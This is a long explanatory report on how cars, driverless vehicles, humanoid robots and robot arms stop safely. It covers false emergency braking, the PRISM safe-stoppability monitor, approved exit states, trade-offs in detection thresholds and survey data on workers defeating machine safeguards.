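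The carmakers' warning is plausible. To stop from 80 kilometres per hour without touching a stationary car, even a car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared has to start 1.2 seconds before the predicted crash. In the earlier example, the driver could still avoid the crash by swerving 0.85 seconds before it, so the car has to brake for some drivers who were about to steer away. Better sensors can reduce other kinds of false braking but not this kind, because they can't detect what a driver is about to do.

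### The delay of the US rule

FMVSS 127 is due to apply to most new cars from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The standard's main requirements would stay the same. NHTSA explained in its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models still did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in poor light.

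Critics of the delay can cite NHTSA's own position two years earlier, in 2024. The carmakers' main US association argued that year that requiring cars to avoid all contact was impracticable, pointing out that only one of the models NHTSA had tested avoided the car ahead in every scenario, and even that one failed some runs of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that this model cost less than the average new car and that its makers hadn't designed it to meet the standard. In tests at 70 kilometres per hour, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target in every run had also risen from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

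NHTSA added at the time that the law allows it to set standards that force carmakers to develop better technology. By that reasoning, 2025 models can be expected to fall short of a 2029 standard, and their failures alone are a weak argument for delaying it. If the standard would save 362 lives a year, a two-year delay could lead to up to about 700 more deaths. The real number is probably lower, since many carmakers will improve their systems anyway.

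False braking could be a better reason to wait, but NHTSA has not yet shown how common it is. In its proposal, the agency asks the public for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, and allows 60 days for comments. The 2029 date still applies until NHTSA finalizes the change.

### Cars without a brake pedal

All these rules assume that somebody is driving. China's standard for automated driving, published in July 2026, covers cars that drive themselves. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a Level 3 car can ask a person on standby to take over. If that person doesn't respond, the car brings itself to a safe stop, but it must not prevent the person from intervening as it stops. A Level 4 car needs nobody on standby. If it fails, it must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how serious the failure is.

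A June 2026 proposal in the United States would drop the requirement for a brake pedal in driverless cars. Passengers in a car without pedals need another way to stop it. Waymo's robotaxis, for example, let passengers ask the car to pull over, and the car then looks for a suitable place. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping at once, because a car that stops in a fast lane endangers everyone behind it.

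A passenger's request to stop a driverless car goes through the same software that drives it. If the passenger wants to get out because that software is failing, the car may not respond. Robots have a separate path for the emergency stop for this reason. A driverless car could have one too, perhaps a button that slows the car gently in its lane and turns on the hazard lights if the car hasn't responded to a request within a few seconds. A child could press the button needlessly, so the braking would have to be mild enough for the traffic behind.

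A stop button lets passengers halt a driverless car but not cancel its braking. Passengers aren't responsible for the driving, so responsibility is no longer a reason to let them overrule the car, but they may still notice what the sensors miss. If the car brakes for a shadow and stops on a level crossing, they have no accelerator to move it and can only get out.

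## Robots that cannot simply halt

A two-legged robot may fall over when it is stopped, because the stop switches off the motors that keep it upright. A driverless car stays on its wheels, even if it stops in a bad place.

### Why a walking robot falls

An industrial arm is bolted to the floor, and its brakes lock the joints when the power goes off. A humanoid stands on its own feet, and many have no leg brakes, so their knees and hips fold when the power goes off.

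Locking the joints wouldn't be enough either. In mid-stride, the robot's momentum carries it over its front foot. Feet can push on the floor but not pull on it, so nothing holds the heel down once the robot begins to tip. A simple model treats the robot as a weight on top of a stick. To come to rest, the robot must be able to support that weight at a point this far ahead of its centre of mass:

x = v·√(h/g)

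Here v is the walking speed, h is the height of the centre of mass, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. At 0.5 metres per second, a slow walk, with the centre of mass 1 metre above the floor, x is 16 centimetres. If the robot freezes while its front foot reaches less far than that, it topples, so it may need another step to stop. According to the Beijing Daily report *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), China's first national standards for humanoids suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people.

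A robot's fall can do more damage than the movement someone wanted to stop. The warehouse humanoid Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall, according to 智东西's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 1,000 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 10 metres. The robot could land on anyone within about 1.8 metres, or further if its arms are outstretched. Protective distances for robot arms are based on the assumption that a stopped robot stays where it is, so they are too short for a robot that might topple when it stops.

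### Keeping control after the button press

A humanoid needs a fallback controller that keeps working after somebody presses the stop button. Pressing the button switches control of the motors from the task program to the fallback controller, which slows the robot, keeps it balanced (with another step or two if necessary), and moves it into a stable resting pose.

A humanoid usually needs motor power to stay standing, so a stop that leaves it upright is category 2 and cannot serve as an emergency stop. If the robot sits or kneels first, it can then power off without falling.

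The fallback controller needs a working battery, motors, balance sensors and computer. If the emergency disables any of these, the robot may fall anyway. If the fallback runs on the same computer as the program it replaces, a computer crash can disable both.

Agility Robotics, the American company that makes Digit, reports in *Built for the Real World* that early versions of the robot had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot. Stopping when the controller's signal disappears is the safe choice for a fixed arm, but it made Digit fall.

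The company later added an onboard safety controller and gave Digit a category 1 stop, which also works if the robot loses communication. After someone presses the button, the motors stay powered until Digit can stop without falling over, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains. The controller's safety functions meet PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. That rating doesn't guarantee that Digit can regain its balance from every position.

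### Safely stoppable states

Somebody may press the button while the robot is standing quietly or while it is leaning across a table. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, ask from which states the fallback controller can still bring the robot safely to rest. A state here means the robot's position, its pose and how it is moving. Their measure is the probability that a stop succeeds:

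V_stop(x) = Pr(∃ T ≤ T_max: x_T ∈ X_terminal and x_t ∈ X_safe for all t ∈ [0, T] | x_0 = x)

The parts of the formula are:

- x, the robot's state at the moment of the stop command
- T, the time at which the robot reaches its resting pose, which must be no later than the time limit T_max
- X_terminal, the set of acceptable resting poses
- X_safe, the set of states in which the robot is balanced, touches nothing it shouldn't and stays within the limits of its joints.

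The robot must stay within X_safe, the set of safe states, throughout the stop. A stop fails if the robot knocks over a shelf, even if it then stands still.

A state x is safely stoppable if V_stop(x) is at least α, a threshold the designer chooses. Suppose 97 of 100 stops from the same state succeed, with small variations in friction and sensor noise. The state is then safely stoppable for α = 0.95 but not for α = 0.99.

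Whether a robot can stop safely depends on its fallback controller as well as its state. For example, a robot with its hand inside a cupboard may hit the shelf above if the controller raises its arms immediately, but may stop safely if the controller first pulls the hand out.

### How PRISM learns to recognise them

Nobody can calculate V_stop exactly for a humanoid with dozens of joints, and testing thousands of bad stops on a real robot would wreck it. Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens therefore trained a neural network on simulated stops, using a method called PRISM. While the robot works, the network, which they call a monitor, estimates whether the robot could stop safely at that moment.

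The robot was a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorised joints. It had to take an object from a cart on a conveyor, carry it to another area and put it down. The fallback controller was a learned program that brought the robot into an upright stance with its arms in a set position. The controller had no information about the robot's surroundings, so it couldn't avoid the cart.

To label a state, the researchers loaded it into a simulator and ran the fallback controller from there. They labelled the state unsafe if the robot fell or hit something, and safe if it reached the final stance without doing either. They ran only one stop from each state, so each label was a yes or no instead of a probability. A network trained on enough of these labels can still learn the probability from how often stops from similar states fail. In this task, the result of a stop also hardly varied, because in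 most failures the legs stood still while the upper body hit something on its way to the final stance.

Most moments in a run are easy to label, because a robot walking through open space can nearly always stop. PRISM therefore takes more samples where the network makes large errors, typically near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. It starts with three recorded runs and samples them evenly. In each later round, it adds three new runs, samples the difficult stretches densely and the rest sparsely, simulates a stop from each sample and retrains the network.

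| Training data from simulation | Runs | Labelled states | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, first round | 3 | 715 | 93.8% | 70.0% |
| PRISM, final round | 54 | 7,339 | 94.3% | 87.9% |
| Even sampling | 30 | 7,212 | 96.4% | 78.3% |
| Even sampling | 54 | 12,564 | 94.8% | 89.2% |

PRISM came within about a percentage point of even sampling over the same 54 runs, with 42% fewer simulated stops. With a similar number of stops, PRISM recognised many more unsafe states than even sampling did over 30 runs, though PRISM also drew on more runs.

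The researchers also sampled states evenly across all 54 simulated runs. Nearly 29% of those states were unsafe, meaning that pressing the stop button would have led to a collision or a fall under the fallback controller.

Most of the danger arose while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. A monitor can also trigger the fallback early, before the robot enters a state from which it can't stop safely. But in this task, a strict rule would probably halt the robot before every pick, since picking takes it into such states. A fallback controller that first withdraws the arm would help more. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar recovery program, which runs before the stop and returns the robot to a state from which it can stop safely.

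### Moving the threshold

Sun and colleagues then varied the threshold in simulation, on test data with equal numbers of safe and unsafe states:

| Threshold | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.49 | 78.6% | 98.4% |
| 0.51 | 88.3% | 96.5% |
| 0.53 | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| 0.55 | 96.8% | 89.1% |
| 0.57 | 98.9% | 81.5% |

A higher threshold should be stricter according to the definition of α, but in these tests a lower threshold is stricter. The network's output in these tests evidently measures danger, so the monitor gives a warning when the output is above the threshold.

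At the strictest setting, the monitor misses one unsafe state in 160 but warns in 38% of the safe ones. At the most lenient setting, it hardly ever gives a false warning but misses nearly one unsafe state in five.

The output also doesn't appear to be a usable probability. The range between 0.47 and 0.49 contains 16.5% of the safe states but only 0.9% of the unsafe ones, so a state with an output of about 0.48 was unsafe only about 5% of the time. Engineers who want stops to succeed with a stated probability would have to recalibrate the output or find the right threshold by testing.

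### The real robot and a high-friction floor

For the tests with real data, the researchers recorded the physical G1 at work. An augmented-reality headset showed virtual surroundings, and software checked whether the robot collided with them, so it could make mistakes without hitting anything real. The researchers trained monitors on up to 33 of these runs and tested them on five others.

| Training data from the real robot | Runs | Labelled states | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised |
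|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 33 | 4,099 | 70.0% | 94.1% |
| Even sampling | 20 | 4,169 | 82.2% | 88.7% |
| Even sampling | 33 | 6,820 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

The PRISM monitor recognised more unsafe states than the other monitors but gave a false warning in three out of ten safe ones. Sun and colleagues regard this caution as an advantage because a missed danger can destroy the robot, though moving the threshold can make any monitor more cautious. Compared with even sampling over the same runs, PRISM recognised 0.8 percentage points more of the unsafe states but 7.3 points fewer of the safe ones, which is no clear improvement. The evidence is firmer that PRISM performed similarly with 40% fewer simulated stops.

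The recorded states came from a real robot, but the stops were simulated, so the test measures how well the monitor predicts the outcomes of simulated stops. A real stop could end differently. Five runs is also a small sample, because neighbouring moments in a run are similar and the monitor tends to get them right or wrong together. The researchers leave it to future work to connect the monitor to the robot's controls so that a warning triggers a stop.

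In simulation, changing the damping of the joints or the response of the motors made almost no difference to a monitor's performance. When floor friction was higher than in training, however, the share of unsafe states that the monitor recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%, while the share of states that were unsafe rose from 30.5% to 36.8%. Of the roughly 8,400 states in each test, the monitor missed about 780 unsafe ones on the high-friction floor, compared with about 290 under normal conditions.

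Sun and colleagues explain that a robot's feet normally slip a little when it brakes hard, which absorbs some of its motion. If the feet grip too well, the robot tips over their edges instead. The monitor's training data included few such falls. Lower friction than usual hardly affected the monitor, which still recognised 86.5% of unsafe states. A company that lays rubber matting to prevent slips might make its robot's monitor less reliable, and would have to test it again.

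### Why 99% accuracy does not amount to SIL 2

A monitor that recognises more than 99% of unsafe states does not necessarily satisfy the requirements of SIL 2, the default level for protective stops, because SIL 2 does not measure the recognition rate. Sun and colleagues conclude that such a monitor does satisfy them.

The 99% may come from the functional safety standard IEC 61508, which requires SIL 2 safety functions that are needed no more than once a year to fail in fewer than one demand in 100. For a monitor that constantly checks a working robot, the SIL 2 limit is instead less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

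Suppose a robot enters an unstoppable state 100 times an hour, and the monitor misses 0.6% of them. That is 0.6 misses an hour, or 600,000 in a million hours. Most do no harm, since a miss matters only if the robot relies on the monitor's wrong answer when it has to stop. But to stay within the limit, fewer than one in 600,000 misses can be dangerous, and the study gives no evidence that the rate is that low.

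SIL 2 also applies to the whole safety function. On the G1, this would include the three cameras that locate the robot in the room, the computer, the fallback controller and the motors. A perfect monitor would not help if the fallback controller then failed to keep the robot balanced. The level covers how engineers specify, build, check and document the system as well, because design mistakes don't occur at a random rate that tests could measure.

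Even the 99.4% figure holds only in simulation, with familiar friction and a threshold that produces many false warnings. The monitor is more convincing as a design tool, because engineers can use it to find where a fallback controller fails before they try it on a real robot.

### A humanoid that kneels when someone approaches

A kneeling robot has less far to fall and can usually rest on a larger area than its two feet. Agility uses kneeling in Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, but Digit 5 is meant to share a space with people at a safe distance without barriers, which the company calls cooperative safety.

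Agility's humanoid robot monitors its surroundings for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position", according to the company's announcement (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In the promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, said that the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot detects. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot also gives visible and audible signals before it moves.

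The robot is still moving while it kneels, though. If kneeling took two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, so someone who came round a corner closer than that could reach the robot before it finished. Standing still may be better when a person is only passing, since kneeling and getting up again takes time and might block the aisle.

All of this depends on the robot detecting the person. Digit 5 runs its detection software on an onboard Nvidia computer. *Built for the Real World* describes the principles Agility Robotics follows, such as measuring how often its AI models fail and checking them after delivery, but gives no detection rates or stopping times.

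Claims Journal reports that Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. That is about 2% of the three million failure-free hours a learned person detector would need to demonstrate PL d by testing alone. The earlier models also worked their hours behind barriers.

The company has a strong commercial reason to remove the barriers. Its business chief, Daniel Diez, says nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own walls. Wheeled robots offer another way to work without barriers. Claims Journal calls legged humanoids less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. A humanoid upper body on a broad, heavy wheeled base stays upright without power, so an ordinary stop works much better on it. Legs are worth their extra risk mainly where the robot has to climb steps or work in spaces too tight for such a base.

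### A safety standard still in draft

No finished international standard covers how robots that balance actively should stop. The one in preparation, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that would fall over without active control, whether they balance on legs, two wheels or something else. It does not cover humanoids in homes or shops.

Agility helped start the project by proposing a standard of this kind. In *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the British trade association MTA invited comments on the formal proposal until April 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed the text as a committee draft, meaning that experts on the responsible committee were reviewing it. A draft normally then goes to the national standards bodies for comments and a vote, so the requirements can still change. DIN, the German standards institute, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

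Manufacturers are thus selling robots for use without barriers before the rules are ready. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months and considers the standards far from ready. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer addressed standards. The review also found that the use of key safety standards lagged behind the technology.

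China has moved faster, with six national standards for humanoids that take effect on 1 April 2027. Besides the suggested speed near people, they require the robot to update its data on its own body at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. A fallback controller needs such speed to keep the robot balanced. But many of the other figures reported in 北京日报 concern performance, such as grasping a rigid object in 90% of attempts, and a robot could meet them without being able to stop safely.

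### Holding a load when permission ends

The PRISM study leaves open what happens to an object in the robot's hands when the robot takes its final stance. Sun and colleagues count falls, collisions and exceeded joint limits as failures, but not a dropped load. This omission matters for a robot that carries glass or a heavy crate.

The load also affects balance. Digit 5 can carry 22.7 kilograms. Holding that load half a metre in front of the robot's centre of mass moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 7.5 centimetres, so the robot has to lean back. If it suddenly lets go, it is leaning too far back and has to correct its balance, and the falling load may hit someone's foot.

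In November 2026, Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, proposed that companies approve "exit states" in advance for robots that lose permission to act. Permission might end because a supervisor withdraws it or because the robot has left the area in which it may work. Nothing need be broken and nobody need be in danger, so this differs from an emergency. But stopping halfway through an action can itself create a risk. For a humanoid moving a crate, the approved exits might look like this:

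| Where the robot is when permission ends | Possible exit |
|---|---|
| Its hands are on the crate, which is still on the shelf | Let go and step back |
| It has just lifted the crate off the shelf | Put the crate back |
| It is walking with the crate | Stop, kneel and set the crate on the floor |
| It is holding the crate above a person's hands | Hold still until the person moves away |

The table does not include finishing the delivery, even though that may be safe. As Gill-Lakhowal points out, a safe action can still be unauthorised. A robot that could choose its own exit might finish the delivery and count that as stopping. It is therefore better for a simple program to choose from a short list of exits, each with limits on time, speed and distance. An emergency stop would still override every exit, because a person in danger can't wait for the robot to put the crate down.

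Some factories already have part of such a list. Gill-Lakhowal mentions PackML and ISA-88, two industrial standards for organising what machines do, along with existing safety functions and the positions equipment takes when it fails. Companies would need to check whether these cover every action of a robot that chooses its movements as it goes.

Gill-Lakhowal suggests withdrawing permission at random points and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved exit. Simulating stops, as the PRISM study did, could extend this test to thousands of points if a dropped or badly placed load also counted as a failure. Companies should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors and who approved the exit.

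Holding still, which seems the most cautious option, works only while the battery lasts, and a full charge runs Digit 5 for about 90 minutes. A robot that waits with a crate in its arms must therefore put the crate down while it still has enough power to do so.

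## Unintended stops and the choice of threshold

An unnecessary stop wastes the owner's time, whether a robot arm brakes or a humanoid puts down its crate and kneels. Engineers could prevent most of these stops by making the monitor less sensitive, but it would then detect real contacts later and miss more of them. They manage this tradeoff mainly by choosing the threshold, the value a reading must exceed before the robot stops.

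### The error curve

Suppose a contact monitor estimates the external torque on one joint 1,000 times a second. With nobody touching the arm, the estimate scatters around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 newton-metres (Nm). A light touch adds 3 Nm. The bell curve then gives both error rates for any threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms in an eight-hour shift | Chance that one check misses the touch |
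|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Nm | 910 | 2% |
| 2.25 Nm | 98 | 7% |
| 2.5 Nm | 8 | 16% |
| 2.6 Nm | 2.9 | 21% |
| 2.75 Nm | 0.5 | 31% |
| 3.0 Nm | 0.03 | 50% |

Engineers usually plot the trade-off between the two error rates as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of contacts detected against the false-alarm rate. Changing the threshold moves the monitor to a different point on the same curve, as in the PRISM tests. Changing the curve requires a better sensor or a better model.

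A touch that lasts a tenth of a second gets 100 checks, so the robot can miss it in one check and still detect it. *Persistent self-supervised learning principle* (2016) makes this point about a flying robot that looks for obstacles in 30 camera images a second. At half a metre per second, the robot has about 30 images to notice an obstacle in time, and it crashes only if it misses the obstacle in all of them. But a false alarm in any image makes it turn away. If 5% of clear images trigger a false alarm, the robot turns needlessly three times in every metre.

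### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that checks 1,000 times a second makes 28.8 million checks in an eight-hour shift. If one check in 10 million gives a false alarm, independently of the others, the robot stops without cause about 2.9 times a shift. In the table, this false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 2.6 Nm. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes the mean time to a false alarm, which is a more informative measure than the error rate per check. Here it is about 2.8 hours.

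If real contact happens once in 100 shifts, the robot stops about 288 times without cause for each real contact. The monitor is extremely accurate on each check, but false stops still predominate because contact-free checks vastly outnumber checks during contact. A worker who assumes that a stop is false will be right more than 99% of the time.

Test data can hide this because they contain far more collisions than a normal shift. *Robust Collision Detection for Robots with Variable Stiffness Actuation by Using MAD-CNN* (Niu, Saad Saoud and Hussain, 2023) reports that a neural network detected all 516 collisions in half an hour of recordings, an average of one every 3.5 seconds. The researchers also tested it on 45 minutes of contact-free motion. Even if it made no false stops in that time, the true rate could be as high as four an hour, or 32 in an eight-hour shift.

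Engineers can also set a limit on false alarms and derive the threshold from it. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can do this with recordings of normal operation. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies it to a two-armed robot. The software takes the highest anomaly score from each normal run and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of future normal runs should exceed it. With unsafe examples, engineers can limit the miss rate instead, according to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025).

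When a job repeats all day, only a tiny share of normal runs can be allowed to trigger a false stop. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) uses 5% as an example, which would allow 144 false stops a shift for a ten-second job repeated 2,880 times. Limiting them to one a shift would take recordings of about 2,880 normal runs, a full shift's worth. The guaranteed limit on false stops also weakens as the robot wears, its sensors drift or people work differently, because the recordings then no longer represent normal operation.

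### Waiting for several alarms in a row

At the 2.0 Nm threshold, about one check in 32,000 gives a false alarm, which causes 910 false stops a shift. If errors were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur about once in a billion checks. Requiring two alarms in a row before stopping would then reduce false stops to 0.03 a shift and delay a real stop by only a millisecond.

A momentum observer with a gain of 50 per second smooths its estimate over about 20 milliseconds, so readings a millisecond apart are nearly the same, and a noise spike that causes one false alarm usually causes another at the next reading. Two readings have to be about 60 milliseconds apart before their noise is nearly unrelated. If the robot waits that long for a second reading, an arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second travels 1.5 centimetres in the meantime, and a contact shorter than the wait may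 go undetected. Because false alarms arrive in bursts, the robot stops less often than it would if the same number of false readings were spread out.

Some errors last longer than a robot can reasonably wait before stopping. A wrong payload setting, for instance, can keep the estimate too high for a whole movement. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) describes a system that warns of a collision only after detecting the danger in several consecutive images, and stops warning only after several clear ones. This reduced errors in every experiment, but only slightly with unedited camera data, where the software made more persistent mistakes, such as splitting one object into two.

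Another method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, adds up evidence over time:

S_new = max(0, S_old + r − b)

Here r is the latest torque estimate and b is an allowance for normal error. The robot stops when the sum S exceeds a limit. With an allowance of 1 Nm and a limit of 19 Nm, the robot stops after ten checks if the estimate holds steady at 3 Nm, and after two if it holds at 11 Nm. Harder contacts therefore stop the robot sooner than lighter ones, whereas the delay is the same for every contact under a rule that counts alarms.

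With CUSUM, faster detection still brings a higher risk of false alarms. In an example in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), the data change at reading 500 and the alarm comes 60 readings later. Trying to detect the change sooner would have set off a false alarm at reading 112.

### Weighing the two errors

To choose a threshold, engineers can compare the expected cost of both errors:

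cost per hour = (false stops per hour × cost of each) + (real contacts per hour × chance of a miss × cost of a miss)

Suppose a false stop costs €4 in lost work, a missed contact costs €200,000 on average, and contact happens once in 100 shifts, or 800 hours. Three made-up thresholds then compare as follows:

| Threshold | False stops per shift | Contacts missed | Hourly cost of false stops | Hourly cost of misses | Total |
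|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | 0.2% | €15.00 | €0.50 | €15.50 |
| Medium | 3 | 1% | €1.50 | €2.50 | €4.00 |
| High | 0.3 | 5% | €0.15 | €12.50 | €12.65 |

The medium threshold is cheapest here. If contact happened 20 times as often, the low threshold would be cheapest, at €25 an hour compared with €51.50 for the medium one. Few companies know how often people touch their robots, and any price for an injury is debatable, so the result is only a rough guide. The force limits in the safety standards apply regardless of the result, so the calculation is useful only for choosing between thresholds that meet them.

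The formula treats a contact as either detected or missed, but a late stop can also injure someone. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016), which concerns attacks on computer-controlled equipment, makes the detection delay depend on the threshold, so the damage it models can grow with the delay. This is more realistic for a robot arm pressing on a hand.

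### Lost production, wear and trust

Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, measured lost production on a factory line where a two-armed robot solders cables to electric motors without a fence. They recorded the robot and the laser scanner's data while it made ten motors with workers nearby, then calculated how much time different stopping rules would have cost:

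| Rule | Added production time |
|---|---|
| Stop if the scanner detects anything within 20 cm of the table | 23% |
| Stop within a distance that varies with the arms' speed | 11% |
| Use a learned monitor that slows the robot before stopping it | 9% |

Work on one motor takes 159 seconds without interruptions. The simplest rule adds about 37 seconds per motor and the learned monitor about 14, though some of the stops were necessary because a worker was close. Kim and colleagues work for the robot's manufacturer, and their ten motors amount to less than half an hour of undisturbed work. They don't report how often the learned monitor missed a person, so the comparison doesn't show whether its shorter delays came with more missed detections.

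Stopping at every touch can also waste time, even when the detector correctly registers contact. In *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, a UR10e arm repeatedly hit hanging buckets and a force gauge while it moved between set points at 0.6 metres per second. When every contact stopped it for a second, it made about eight stops and took 14.5 seconds per round. When it stopped only if the estimated force exceeded the safety limit, it made four stops and took 8 seconds. Each avoided stop saved about 1.6 seconds, including the time to brake and speed up again.

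The saving depends on never underestimating the force. For the force gauge, the estimate was 175 newtons. The measured force, corrected for a layer of foam, averaged 117 newtons with a standard deviation of 53, so some impacts may have exceeded the estimate.

There is less evidence on wear. The same study suggests that frequent stops may harm a robot's components but does not measure this. ABB prefers controlled stops and the pad maker warns against category 0 stops, which suggests that hard stops do more damage, but neither company gives a figure for the wear per stop.

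Unintended stops could plausibly erode trust, but this effect is poorly measured. *Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018) warns that too many collision warnings may desensitise drivers, who then ignore later ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* says that false alarms cause "alert fatigue" and erode trust. Neither paper tested this on people who work with robots. Unlike a warning, a stop takes effect even if people ignore it, so lost trust becomes dangerous mainly when people restart the robot without looking or disable the monitor.

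### How often people bypass safeguards

Defeating a safeguard means deliberately disabling it, for example by taping down a switch. In two German surveys, safety experts estimated how common this is. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) covers the metalworking industry, and DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, covers all sectors.

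| | 2006 study | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 940 | 839 |
| What the percentages refer to | Protective devices | Machines |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The lower total doesn't prove that the problem has shrunk. The newer survey's estimate for woodworking and metalworking was 39.6% of machines, though 57% of all respondents believed that defeating protective devices had become less common over the past decade. The two surveys' percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 2006 study's 37% was a share of protective devices, and a machine can have several. A DGUV press release on that study wrongly gave the figure as a share of machines.

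Both surveys rely on estimates and cover machines in general, so the share of defeated safeguards on robots could be quite different. The answers in the newer survey also varied widely. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item on that survey, attributes about 10,000 workplace injuries a year to defeated protective devices.

People mostly defeat safeguards that get in the way of a task. In the newer survey, 63% of respondents named troubleshooting as a typical occasion for doing so, 52% named setting up a machine and 51% named repairs. According to KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), many machines, both new and old, have no safe way of doing these jobs with the safeguard in place. An operating mode that lets a worker holding an enabling device watch the machine move slowly removes much of the incentive to defeat the safeguard.

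Neither survey shows that unintended stops make people disable safeguards. In the newer one, 45% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened, but only 15% said the same of light barriers and similar devices. If false alarms were the main reason for defeating safeguards, the figure for light barriers would probably be higher. But the 15% figure also covers two-hand controls and pressure mats, and the survey didn't ask how often each device stopped a machine needlessly.

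Managers have a strong influence. Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard. The accident rate was 36.8% where managers tolerated defeating safeguards and 17.9% elsewhere. These rates appear to be the share of respondents who knew of an accident caused by defeating. Companies that tolerate it may be careless in other ways too, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of tolerance alone.

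### Whether an unintended stop is harmless

The usual argument for a sensitive monitor is that a needless stop wastes only seconds, while a missed one can seriously injure someone. *AuraSense* (2021), a study of a robot arm that senses objects near its surface, sets a threshold that balances false alarms against missed detections. It then notes that a lower threshold would detect more approaches and do little harm, because a false alarm only halts the robot briefly.

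That is reasonable for one stop of a bolted-down arm that restarts safely. But a humanoid may fall, an arm may drop what it is carrying, and a car that brakes unexpectedly may cause a collision. A stop may also lead someone to enter the danger zone to look for a fault. Most of the deaths in the Japanese accident records happened during troubleshooting, so a monitor that causes needless troubleshooting can increase the danger.

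The argument also assumes that people leave the monitor switched on. In the cost example, the low threshold misses 0.2% of contacts and the medium one 1%. Suppose the 30 false stops a shift annoy workers into sometimes disabling the monitor, which then misses everything. If it is off more than 0.8% of the time, or about four minutes a shift, the low threshold misses more contacts overall than the medium one. Workers are likely to disable the monitor when they have to reach into the machine, so even less than four minutes could cancel the benefit.

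It is unknown how often workers would disable such a monitor, and a company can make disabling it difficult. A low threshold is therefore still a good choice where stops are rare or cause little disruption and nobody can easily switch the monitor off. In other cases, engineers should count the false stops before they assume that extra sensitivity makes people safer.

### Reducing both errors

A better model of the robot's normal behaviour can reduce false alarms without raising the threshold. In *Collision Detection for Low-Cost Robot Manipulators Using Probabilistic Residual Torque Modeling*, Shao, Singh and colleagues used a cheap four-joint arm with no torque or current sensors. They ran it through varied contact-free movements and recorded which torque residuals were normal at each joint speed. The software then reports a collision when the combination of speed and residual is improbable.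 At the same detection rate, it spent less than half as much contact-free time in false alarm as a conventional momentum observer. The study measured the duration of false alarms rather than their number, so unintended stops may not have fallen by the same proportion.

A threshold that adapts to the robot's motion also helps. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) tested one on a walking robot with an arm. The threshold varied with joint speed and the scatter of the force estimate, and the standing robot detected collisions 14 milliseconds sooner on average than with a fixed threshold. Extra sensors can bring similar gains, as Mohammad and colleagues found with the inertial sensor on their parallel robot.

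Two sensors with independent errors can substantially improve the rates of both false alarms and missed touches. Suppose a second sensor is as good as the one in the first table, and the robot stops only when both readings exceed 2.0 Nm. False alarms then fall to about 0.03 a shift, and a single check misses the light touch 4.5% of the time. One sensor needs a threshold of 3.0 Nm to give so few false alarms, and at that threshold it misses the touch half the time.

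The errors have to be independent. Two torque estimates that use the same wrong payload setting will both be wrong. Touch-sensitive skin and joint torque sensors share fewer causes of error. Requiring agreement also allows one failed sensor to prevent every stop, so the system has to detect such a fault and stop the robot for that reason alone.

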